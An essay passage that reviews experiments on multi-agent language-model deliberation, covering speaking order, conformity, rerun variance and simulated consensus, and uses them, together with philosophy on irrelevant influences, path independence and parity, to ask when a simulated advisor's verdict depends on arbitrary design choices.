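Grok 4.20 is the exception. Its average fell by about 40 percent with the second rewording, which kept every rule but used more formal language. Rerunning the original prompt alone would not have revealed this sensitivity, because the average was steady across reruns.

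Outcomes can also differ between runs when the average is steady. With a 90 percent risk of loss, GPT-5.6 Luna's players contributed 19.8 units on average, just below the 20 each needed to give, and seven of the ten games reached the target. A deliberation that ends in a vote has a similar threshold, so small changes in the participants' views can reverse its verdict.

In a study of voting advice, the overall results were again much steadier than the individual ones. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 German voters based on their views on taxes, immigration and climate policy. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the exercise, 85 percent of voters got the same recommendation. About 900 got a different one, but these differences nearly cancelled out, so each party's share of the recommendations barely changed.

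The stable shares don't show that the advice was good. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, while a simple formula that matched voters to parties on the same three issues recommended it to about 19 percent. Since repeated runs gave similar shares, this gap seems to be a consistent bias rather than an accident of one run. Stable totals also don't help an individual voter, just as knowing what share of people like her should stay in medicine wouldn't help Susan.

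Two attempts per voter can't show how the instability is distributed across voters. If there were only two possible recommendations, 85 percent agreement could mean that Gemini gave every voter their usual recommendation 92 percent of the time. It could also mean that 70 percent of voters always got the same party and the other 30 percent got one of the two at random, with equal odds.

Researchers can ask about each case many times to tell whether a change in wording altered the verdict or the verdict would have varied anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which four models judged moral scenarios 15 times each and then judged altered versions. The models were more likely to change their verdict on an altered version if their verdicts on the original had varied. The estimated chance of a change was between 15 and 25 percent, depending on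 the model, when the original verdicts were almost unanimous, and between 35 and 55 percent when they were much more varied.

Altering a scenario had the most effect on cases that were already difficult for the models to settle, which partly supports the view that the variation is mere vagueness. But verdicts that hardly varied between reruns still changed 15 to 25 percent of the time after an alteration. Vagueness doesn't explain those changes, though the alterations may have provided a good reason to judge the case differently.

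## Speaking order, rules and the mix of models in simulated deliberation

A designer who simulates Susan's selves with language models must also choose the rules of their discussion, which reruns and formatting changes leave the same. The designer decides whether the selves answer at the same time or in turn, who goes first, who reads whose answers, how they settle on a verdict and which models play them. Researchers have varied most of these choices to see their effects.

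### Answering at the same time or in turn

On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, people describe a conflict from their own lives and readers decide who was at fault. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate each of the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which readers disagreed most. The possible verdicts were that the writer, the other side, everyone or nobody was at fault, or that the post left out something important.

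In the simultaneous version, two models first judged the post separately. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | First model changed | Second model changed | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
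| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

GPT looks extremely stubborn here. It gave way to Gemini in only six of the 1,000 debates.

In the sequential version, the second model read the first model's answer before giving its own. About 90 percent of debates between Claude and GPT ended in agreement after one round when Claude spoke first, but only 40 percent did when GPT spoke first. When neither model could see the other's answer, they had agreed immediately on 66 percent of the posts, so GPT was apparently following Claude, while Claude, if anything, disagreed more after reading GPT's answer.

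Speaking order also changed the verdicts. In debates among all three models, the final verdict cleared the writer of blame for over 70 percent of posts when GPT spoke first and Claude last. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Inertia and conformity

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = b + d + α · (1 if the model gave v last round) + γ₁ · (times others gave v in earlier rounds) + γ₂ · (earlier speakers this round who gave v).

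Here b is the model's general preference for that verdict and d is the effect of the particular post on the verdict's score. The probability of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. α measures inertia, a model's tendency to repeat its own verdicts, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity, its tendency to repeat those of other models. Adding γ₂ to a verdict's score multiplies the odds of that verdict by e^γ₂. The table gives these multipliers.

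| Model | Its own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching speaker earlier this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would blame the writer with probability 0.3 if it spoke first. If one earlier speaker has blamed the writer, the probability rises to about 0.80 for GPT and 0.69 for Gemini, but only to 0.31 for Claude.

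GPT has both the most inertia and the most conformity within a round, which is possible because the effect of another model's answer depends on when GPT reads it. Suppose GPT has no other reason to prefer either of two verdicts. If it has already chosen one when it reads that Claude chose the other, the odds are about six to one (8.31 to 1.30) that it keeps its own. If it reads Claude's answer before choosing, the odds are about nine to one that it copies Claude.

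GPT's response to Claude's arguments apparently depended on whether it had already committed to a verdict. Their persuasiveness alone doesn't seem to explain GPT's behavior, because it also read Claude's arguments in the simultaneous debates and rarely changed its verdict there.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had strong inertia, but its odds of giving a verdict roughly halved if an earlier speaker had given that verdict. A designer therefore can't correct for speaking order by assuming that first speakers always gain influence.

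The models' stated reasons changed along with their verdicts. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the values the two models cited grew by 30 to 60 percent. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal autonomy after changing their verdicts. This could reflect persuasion, but a model that copies another's verdict may also copy its justification.

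Telling a model that it will take part in a debate can change its verdicts before the debate begins. Gemini cleared the writer in 26 to 27 percent of posts across three runs when it worked alone. When it was instructed to debate, it cleared the writer in 51 to 52 percent of posts in the first round, before it had read any other model's answer. Instructing the models to give agreement as much weight as the right verdict made all three change their verdicts more often. The share of debates that never reached agreement fell in GPT's two pairings but rose slightly when Claude debated Gemini.

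Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate experiment only once, with a setting that makes the models' output partly random. The totals over 1,000 posts are probably reliable, but for any single post, nobody can tell whether the order or chance changed the verdict. Newer models have also replaced all three main models. GPT-4.1's tendencies may have disappeared with it, but anyone simulating deliberation must still choose between simultaneous and sequential discussion.

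### First speakers on questions with correct answers

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested speaking order on about 800 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks in science, mathematics and other subjects. Each debate had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The three models spoke in turn for four rounds, then decided by majority vote. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairings of weaker and stronger models, with the stronger model speaking first in one condition and last in the other.

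| Measure | Stronger model last | Stronger model first |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer prevailed over the weaker side's | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Final answer was correct | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The first row covers only questions on which the two sides gave different answers when working alone and the debate ended with one of those answers. Speaking first raised the share of these questions that the stronger model won by 21 percentage points, but raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. These questions made up around 45 percent of the total, so the order changed which side prevailed on roughly 9 percent of all questions, even after opposite changes cancelled out. Many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another or were offset by a right answer lost elsewhere.

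A question of value has no accuracy score, so the 9 percent would simply be different verdicts. A designer who looked only at accuracy might overlook this and treat speaking order as a minor detail. The designer also could not just let the best reasoner speak first, because Susan's medical and artistic selves may reason equally well.

Speaking order mattered less when the stronger model was much more accurate than the weaker ones. Each extra percentage point of difference in accuracy reduced the effect of order on influence by about 0.39 points. The average accuracy gap was 21 points, so if the trend continued to equally accurate models, the effect on influence would be about 29 points instead of 21. This extrapolation is speculative, but it suggests that speaking order may matter more when no participant has a clear advantage.

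Xu and colleagues partly corrected the problem by instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. Its influence rose by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6. Also making the weaker models more agreeable raised its influence further, but accuracy fell by almost a point, presumably because the weaker models had stopped contributing useful objections. A designer without correct answers to check against could not find the best level of stubbornness.

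### Who reads whom, and where the group starts

In a large group, participants may read what only some of the others write. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, simulated groups of 25 people with different jobs and opinions, who discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or party politics for ten rounds. They used three small models and three random seeds. A separate model rated each participant's position from its text on a scale from −1 to 1.

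Every discussion had a matching solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. This separates the effect of reading other agents' replies from the model's own drift. The agents started evenly divided between the two sides.

| Network | Others each agent reads | Average loss of variance | Runs that ended on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 44% | – |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 86% | 21 of 36 |
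| Ring with a few shortcuts | 6 on average | 70% | 12 of 36 |
| Two loosely linked communities | 6 to 7 on average | 82% | 20 of 36 |

The last column counts the runs in which all agents that still held a position were on the same side. Groups ended with less variety than their solo versions in 98 of 108 runs. But the solo agents also lost almost half of their variety without hearing any objections, so looking only at the groups would overstate how much of the loss discussion caused.

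The groups also didn't settle on the compromise near the middle that DeGroot's averaging model predicts for an evenly divided group whose members have equal influence. In 21 of the 108 groups, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme.

The evidence about the networks themselves is weak. The clearest difference was between the ring and the network where everyone reads everyone, but agents in those two networks also read very different numbers of other agents. The difference was no longer clear when Fadel and colleagues used the positions the agents declared instead of the positions the scoring model assigned them. When the model, topic and type of network stayed the same, all three seeds led to the same kind of ending in only 8 of 36 cases. The seed also changed the agents' starting opinions and places in the network, so the differences between seeds aren't purely run-to-run variance.

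One remedy for the effect of argument order is to have each agent answer twice, once with each side's arguments first, and change its position only if both answers move in the same direction. Combined with several other measures, such as hiding names, this reduced the number of one-sided endings from 53 to 5. However, these measures mostly slowed the loss of variety. By the last round, the variance had still halved in 91 of 108 runs, compared with 105 without them.

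The initial balance of opinion can also decide where a group ends up. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one of 50 agents at random, told it what the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. If m is the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the probability that the agent chose the first was close to

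P(m) = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h is the model's own bias. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight preference for the first opinion. In a very large group, if at least 41 percent support it at the start, nearly everyone will end up supporting it. If 39 percent do, more than 96 percent will end up against it. With h at 0.4, the first opinion wins from any start.

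De Marzo and colleagues found both patterns in real models. With Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly divided between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex moved towards self-identification, but groups in which 45 of 50 agents started out favouring classification by sex almost always stayed there. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the same model always ended up favouring renewables. In over 60 percent of about a hundred pairs of opinions, a strong enough initial majority can last. The agents had no memory and saw only each other's positions, so these results are about following a majority. Exchanging arguments might have weakened the effect.

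Group size can also affect the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, override it or create a new one, and that the effect doesn't change steadily with group size. Above a certain size, how a group develops becomes predictable from its starting opinions. Adding participants can therefore remove the effect of chance without removing the effect of those opinions.

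### Decision rules and the choice of participants

The best rule for ending a debate depends on the participants and the question. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that larger models generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion, while small ones did much better when they voted. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compared rules on a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. Voting did better on the test as a whole, where most questions have answers, but rules that require consensus did better on the unanswerable questions. Susan may not know in advance whether her question has an answer, which makes it hard for her to choose between these rules.

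Minor rules can matter as well. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes a debating program that uses the first agent's answer if a vote has produced no decision by the last round. Someone could choose this default just to make sure the program ends, but it gives the first agent extra power whenever the group is divided.

The characteristics a designer gives simulated participants influence the result. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) varied six characteristics of participants debating moral dilemmas. Political ideology and personality were the strongest predictors of what they decided and how they persuaded others. Shimao and colleagues also found that roles and a mix of models changed how fast committees diverged.

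Models from different companies give less independent opinions than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, so using better models may make a committee less independent.

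In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) tested how mixing models affects a discussion. Mixed groups improved their average member's answer more than uniform groups did, but fell further short of their best member's initial answer. Both effects came from the greater variety of initial answers in mixed groups, and mixing models made no further difference once the researchers accounted for that variety. A designer who wants diversity should therefore check how much the participants' initial answers differ.

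### What a committee of models shows about people

Simulated committees would be much more informative if they reflected as people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether they do by replaying 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks which of several cards people must turn over to check a rule about vowels and even numbers. Each agent started with the answer one human participant had given before the discussion.

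Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 percent ended in complete agreement. Simulated versions of these groups did so 85 percent of the time with a DeepSeek model in its ordinary mode and 96 percent of the time in its reasoning mode. In a version of the puzzle that replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words, 99 percent of all the groups simulated in reasoning mode agreed, and 74 percent agreed on a wrong answer.

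When Shao also hid the agents' messages from each other, complete agreement in the ordinary mode fell from 87 to 31 percent, so most of it had come from reading each other's messages. In the reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 percent. The copies had reached the same answer separately, presumably because they were the same model working on a familiar puzzle. Unanimity can therefore come from conformity or from shared training, and a transcript of the final round looks the same in both cases.

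A logic puzzle may be a poor guide to questions of value. When Shao compared agents with students in classroom discussions about the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents converged less than the students had, but the comparison had only five groups and 20 people. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has much more evidence, from 2,788 Americans who discussed 107 contested topics, ranging from euthanasia to astrology, in groups of four. Participants gave their private opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions.

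Chuang and colleagues then simulated a sample of these groups, giving each agent one participant's background and initial opinion. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among agents run on Llama-3.1-8B. The agents moved too readily towards the opinions of whoever they were talking to. Further training on the human conversations reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than among people.

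Simulated groups can also reach results similar to those of human groups through a different process. In Tak and colleagues' study, both kinds of group improved their average member's answer more often than they beat their best member's. But the simulated agents followed majorities more, settled earlier and were less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had chosen. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) likewise found that six models, like people, became more willing to harm one person to help several after group discussion, but for different reasons.

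The agents often agreed because they copied each other or had the same training, and neither is an improvement on human reflection. A defender of simulated deliberation could reply that idealized deliberators should agree more often than ordinary people because they notice more and make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't explain agreement of this kind. If ten copies of a model all tell Susan to stay in medicine, that is very weak evidence that ten well-informed versions of her would say the same.

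The experiments on speaking order have a similar limitation. They show that a particular committee is sensitive to order, but people who yield less to others might be less sensitive. The trolley experiments did find order effects in people, but those came from the order of cases rather than of speakers.

Resemblance to people matters differently if the committee itself makes the decision. Under Leike's proposal to imitate citizens' panels, for example, the models' sensitivity to speaking order would directly affect the outcome. The extra training that Chuang and colleagues tried is a step towards better imitations, and it also helped on topics the models hadn't trained on. But a simulated group can converge as much as a human group and still settle on a different opinion.

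## When dependence on a detail counts against a verdict

The verdicts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates changed when a different model spoke first. Verdicts also changed when Gordon and colleagues let moderators choose who sat on simulated juries. The effect of speaking order looks like a fault in the procedure. But the change in jury verdicts may be what the moderators wanted, since a jury that returned the same verdict whoever sat on it would be ignoring its members. So anyone who objects that a verdict depends on a design choice has to explain why that choice shouldn't matter.

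### What makes a parameter arbitrary

The philosopher Roger White begins *You just believe that because* (2010) with an example. White believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and helps to justify it. If White believed it only because a hypnotist had suggested it, the explanation would not help to justify the belief.

Design parameters can be tested in the same way, by asking whether anyone could sensibly cite the setting as a reason for the verdict. That a town's residents want a hospital is a reason to build one, but that Susan had porridge for breakfast is not a reason for her to stay in medicine. Whether a setting is relevant also depends on the question being decided. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, points out that being born in San Francisco may influence Elise's beliefs about gay rights without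 bearing on their truth, although it does bear on the truth of her beliefs about where she was born. Similarly, Susan's breakfast is relevant to whether she will be hungry at noon.

Calling the difference between two settings arbitrary is more accurate than calling a whole parameter arbitrary. A designer has good reasons to let Susan deliberate for a month instead of a minute, but probably none to prefer 30 days to 31. The designer can defend putting an introductory book before an advanced one, but may have no reason to put one memoir before another. Deciding which citizens are eligible for a panel involves taking a view about whose opinions count, but nobody has a reason to prefer one random draw of twelve eligible citizens to another.

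Including chimpanzees is a harder case. A designer can argue that they should be included because they can suffer. Someone who thinks only human wishes should count will reject that reason, but they are then accusing the designer of a moral mistake, not an arbitrary choice. However, if the deliberation concludes that chimpanzees' interests matter, and does so only when chimpanzees are included, the verdict adds little support to the premise that justified including them.

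### Path independence

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a group's final choice should not depend on the path by which the group reached it. Plott (1973) stated this requirement, path independence, in several precise forms. In one form, C(S) stands for the options that someone would choose from a set S. For any two sets A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)),

where A ∪ B contains everything in either set. The left side describes choosing from all the options at once. The right side describes choosing from each set separately and then choosing among the winners.

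Majority voting violates this requirement when there is a cycle, and so can one person following a sensible-looking rule. Suppose Susan is deciding whether to give away 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of her income. She distrusts extremes, so she always picks the middle option, or the lower of the middle two if the number of options is even.

| How she groups the options | Winners of each group | Final choice |
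|---|---|---|
| All five together | – | 30 percent |
| 10, 20, 30 and then 40, 50 | 20 and 40 | 20 percent |
| 10, 20 and then 30, 40, 50 | 10 and 40 | 10 percent |

The main argument for requiring path independence is that the grouping is no reason to give 10 percent instead of 30. The requirement is also useful in practice, because no advisor can consider every possible life at once. If an advisor's choices are path independent, a designer can divide 10,000 lives equally among 100 copies of her, let each copy pick the best life in its group, and then have one copy compare the winners. The result will be the same as if a single copy had considered all 10,000 together.

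Susan might reply that the range of options is informative. Perhaps the charity offers 10 to 50 percent because experienced donors consider these amounts reasonable, which makes the middle a good guess. But in that case she should learn the full range before she starts. If she then prefers whatever is closest to 30 percent, she will choose 30 percent however she groups the options.

A better objection is that the formula assumes a fixed way of choosing, and reflection can change how someone chooses. Susan might compare teaching with painting, discover that she hates working alone, and then see medicine differently. Preventing such discoveries would defeat the purpose of reflection. It seems fairer to require path independence only after she has considered everything, when regrouping the same options should no longer change her choice. Even then, satisfying the requirement proves little, because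 someone who always chooses the career that comes first in the alphabet also satisfies it.

### Cohen's choice of graduate school

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic–synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. (The distinction separates statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that are true because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. The pattern disturbed Cohen because studying at Oxford is "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

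A review of Cohen's book in New Left Review finds it strained to call such beliefs irrational, since few people think their beliefs are irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. That is a fair point about many beliefs people grow up with, but it doesn't apply to the Oxford example, because Cohen had heard Harvard's case. Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good reasons for a belief can count a fortunate upbringing as luck. Vavova objects that a person who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine can't dismiss the news that way.

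According to Vavova, White thinks the real problem is disagreement. Even if Harvard had no graduate students, Cohen could predict that intelligent people who studied there would reject the distinction, and that prediction is what should worry him. Vavova replies that an irrelevant influence can matter even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, discovering this should shake their confidence. Vavova regards disagreement and irrelevant influences as two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake.

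But not every influence is evidence of a mistake. Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden images that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, you believe it works, and so you must have seen the harmless video. The experimenters might also have seen hidden images at some time, but they have no particular reason to think so, whereas you have a 50 percent chance of having been misled.

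Vavova concludes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. White worries that demanding independent proof of one's own reliability leads to general scepticism. Vavova's principle avoids this because people have to revise a belief only when they have independent evidence of error. Cohen seems to have such evidence, since he considered Harvard and Oxford equally good places to learn philosophy and at least one of them was producing mistaken opinions. He could keep his belief if, for instance, he knew that Harvard students tended to follow a charismatic teacher uncritically and Oxford students didn't.

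For Susan, the principle implies that the mere possibility of a different verdict under another order of essays counts for much less than a copy of her who has actually reached one. Suppose the question has a correct yes-or-no answer, each order is right 80 percent of the time on similar questions, and mistakes under the two orders are independent. Once the verdicts conflict, each is right with probability 0.5. If her order is right 80 percent of the time and the other only 60 percent, the probability that hers is right is

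(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

She can then keep her verdict, with less confidence, because her reason for trusting her order doesn't depend on the verdict itself.

Many cases will be less clear. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", where learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives someone reason to worry but not to abandon the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a reason to investigate further. Likewise, a designer who knows that order affects philosophers' judgments about runaway vehicles, but not whether it affects Susan's judgments about careers, has a reason to try the other order.

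### If there is no truth to miss

Vavova's diagnosis of Cohen's actual situation explicitly assumes that there is a fact about the analytic–synthetic distinction, so one side must be mistaken. A constitutive theorist recognises no such independent fact about Susan's career. White's version of the worry is also weaker on this view, because two copies of Susan who choose different careers may not disagree about anything, just as two people don't disagree when one enjoys chocolate and the other strawberry.

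Susan could still have violated her own standards. Vavova makes this point about permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. Even if either conclusion would be rational, a person may have reached hers through poor memory or wishful thinking, which she would reject. Similarly, Susan may believe that the order in which she reads two memoirs shouldn't affect how much weight she gives them. If she discovers that it did, she has a reason to reconsider her verdict, whether or not there is an independent truth about careers.

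The theorist can also be mistaken about which specification makes things valuable. A theorist with a philosophy degree may think the authoritative advisor is the one who has read philosophy, while a theorist who studied literature may think it is the one who has read novels. Their theories conflict even if the advisors' verdicts don't, so Cohen's question applies to the theorists.

If neither copy has violated her standards and the theorist has no reason to favour one specification, the theorist should withdraw the claim that the theory makes medicine better than painting. It would make no sense for Susan to be 50 percent confident that medicine is good for her, because further inquiry could not reveal the answer.

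### How bad each self thinks the other verdict is

Even a clear conflict between verdicts may not matter much. To find out whether it does, a designer can ask the Susan at the end of each run to score the other run's verdict. Her own verdict gets 100, and some fallback, such as an office job, gets 0. If each gives the other's verdict 97, it matters little which one the actual Susan follows. If each gives it 5, following the wrong one would be almost as bad as taking the office job.

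A lottery can give these numbers a definite meaning. If the Susan who chose medicine scores painting at 97, she is indifferent between painting for certain and a gamble with a 97 percent chance of medicine and a 3 percent chance of the office job. If she scores painting at 5, she would rather take even a 10 percent chance of medicine, with the office job otherwise, than paint for certain. (This assumes that she treats risks consistently.)

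The fallback has to be realistic. Suppose painting scores 5, and the designer then moves the zero point from the office job to a life of constant pain, which would have scored −1,900 on the original scale. Painting's score rises to (5 + 1,900) / (100 + 1,900), or about 95, although nobody's opinion of painting has changed. Even with a realistic fallback, a score of 97 is reassuring only if 3 percent of the distance to the fallback is a small loss, which it might not be in a decision about humanity's survival.

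For many runs, let pᵢ be the share that return verdict i, and let sᵢⱼ be the score that selves who chose i give to j. The average score that one randomly chosen self gives to another's verdict is

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · sᵢⱼ.

| Share of runs for each verdict | Scores for the other verdict | How often two runs agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 97 and 97 | 58% | 98.7 |
| 70% and 30% | 5 and 5 | 58% | 60.1 |
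| 95% and 5% | −900 from the majority, 97 from the minority | 90.5% | 52.4 |

The procedure whose runs agree most often has the lowest average, because one run in twenty produces a recommendation that the other selves consider terrible. A designer who reported only how often runs agreed would make it look like the safest of the three.

The averages in the table assume that points are worth the same to every self, and Adler's doubts about comparing advisors' "moral satisfaction" apply here too. But if both selves give each other's verdict 97, we can tell that each considers the difference small by her own standards, and if both give 5, that each considers it large, without comparing one self's points with the other's.

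Comparison becomes unavoidable when the scores are lopsided. If the Susan who chose medicine gives painting 97 and the Susan who chose painting gives medicine 5, recommending painting as a compromise would reward the second Susan for scoring medicine harshly. Fanatics would benefit in the same way. The scores are therefore better for showing where a conflict is serious than for deciding which verdict should win.

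Each self should also understand what she is scoring. She could score it immediately and again after reading how the other Susan reached her verdict. If the score for painting rises from 5 to 80, much of the apparent conflict came from unfamiliarity. High scores from both selves don't prove that either verdict is good, since two selves who have neglected the same victims may be very tolerant of each other's conclusions.

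### Options on a par

The scores assume that Susan can always say whether painting is better than medicine, worse, or exactly as good. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some comparisons don't fit any of these descriptions. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving.

The blog post *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out Chang's argument. Suppose Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. A slightly more creative Mozart apparently still wouldn't be more creative than Michelangelo. But if the two had been equal, any improvement would have put Mozart ahead, so they can't have been equal. The same reasoning applies if Susan can't rank medicine and painting, and still couldn't if doctors earned an extra $500 a year.

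Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. If Talentlessi improves a little at a time, he eventually becomes as good as Mozart, and it seems that no single small improvement could make him impossible to compare with Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, and since neither is better and they aren't equal, Chang says they are "on a par".

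In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the chain relies on the vagueness of "comparable". A similar chain would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson's objection weakens the case for calling the options on a par, but it doesn't affect the argument that they aren't equal, which doesn't use the chain. Chang replies to a different vagueness objection by arguing that cases of this kind are not merely borderline cases of "better" or "equally good".

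Parity is hard to express in scores. If Susan gives painting 100, she implies that it equals medicine, and if she gives it 99, she implies that it is worse. With a range such as 90 to 110, medicine would stay inside the range after a small bonus for doctors, but Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, with a mathematical proof, that representing values as intervals is incompatible with parity. The simplest remedy is to let each self answer "on a par" instead of giving a number, and then ask whether a small bonus would change her answer.

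A rule for choosing between options on a par can create path dependence. Suppose Susan switches to the newer option whenever two are on a par. She starts with medicine plus the $500 bonus and switches to painting. She then compares painting with medicine without the bonus and switches again, which returns her to her original career with $500 less a year. She can avoid this by keeping every option that no other option beats. She then keeps painting and medicine with the bonus, however she groups the three options, so her choice satisfies path independence.

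Parity can excuse a conflict between runs only if it fits what the selves report. If each Susan says that she could easily have gone the other way, parity may explain why they chose differently. But if each gives the other's career a 5, neither regards the careers as on a par. A constitutive theorist who insisted that they were would be overruling the judgments that are supposed to settle the question.

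### What a defender should report

A reader can't tell whether Susan's verdict depends on arbitrary details unless the verdict's defender says which parameters were varied. Suppose the original specification gives Susan a surgeon's memoir before a painter's and has doctors discuss her case. The defender could report the tests as follows.

| Parameter | Change | Verdicts | Scores for each other's verdict |
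|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 100 different seeds | Full-time medicine in 70 runs, four days a week in 30 | 97 and 96 |
| Order of memoirs | Painter's memoir first | Medicine in 20% of runs, painting in 80% | 5 and 8 |
| Participants | Artists instead of doctors | Medicine in 40% of runs, painting in 60% | 40 and 35 |
| Susan's starting age | Not varied | – | – |

Chance affects how many days Susan should work, but neither group of selves considers the difference important. The order of the memoirs is a serious problem because it usually changes which career she should choose, each side thinks the other's choice is nearly as bad as the office job, and nobody can cite the order as a reason for either career. The defender should also report the results for the two orders separately. Medicine won every run with the original order and 20 percent with the new one, so pooling equal numbers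 of runs would give it 60 percent, which isn't its win rate under either order.

Readers could disagree about whether the effect of replacing doctors with artists counts against the verdict. If Susan wants advice from people who know what a medical career is like, the defender has a reason for choosing doctors and can state it beside the result so that readers can dispute it. If the designer chose doctors only because they were easy to recruit, the effect counts against the verdict, as the memoirs do.

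For parameters in the last row, we know only that nobody has checked whether they affect the verdict. A defender should still list them, because a verdict can look very stable if she varies only the details that don't affect it. She should also try some changes together, since artists might have a larger effect when the painter's memoir comes first.

Given these results, a defender who treats the verdict as evidence could still recommend medicine, though with less confidence, if she had independent grounds for trusting the original order. A constitutive theorist with no reason to prefer either order could say that both careers are better for Susan than the office job, provided the selves from both orders agree on that, but could not say that medicine is better than painting.
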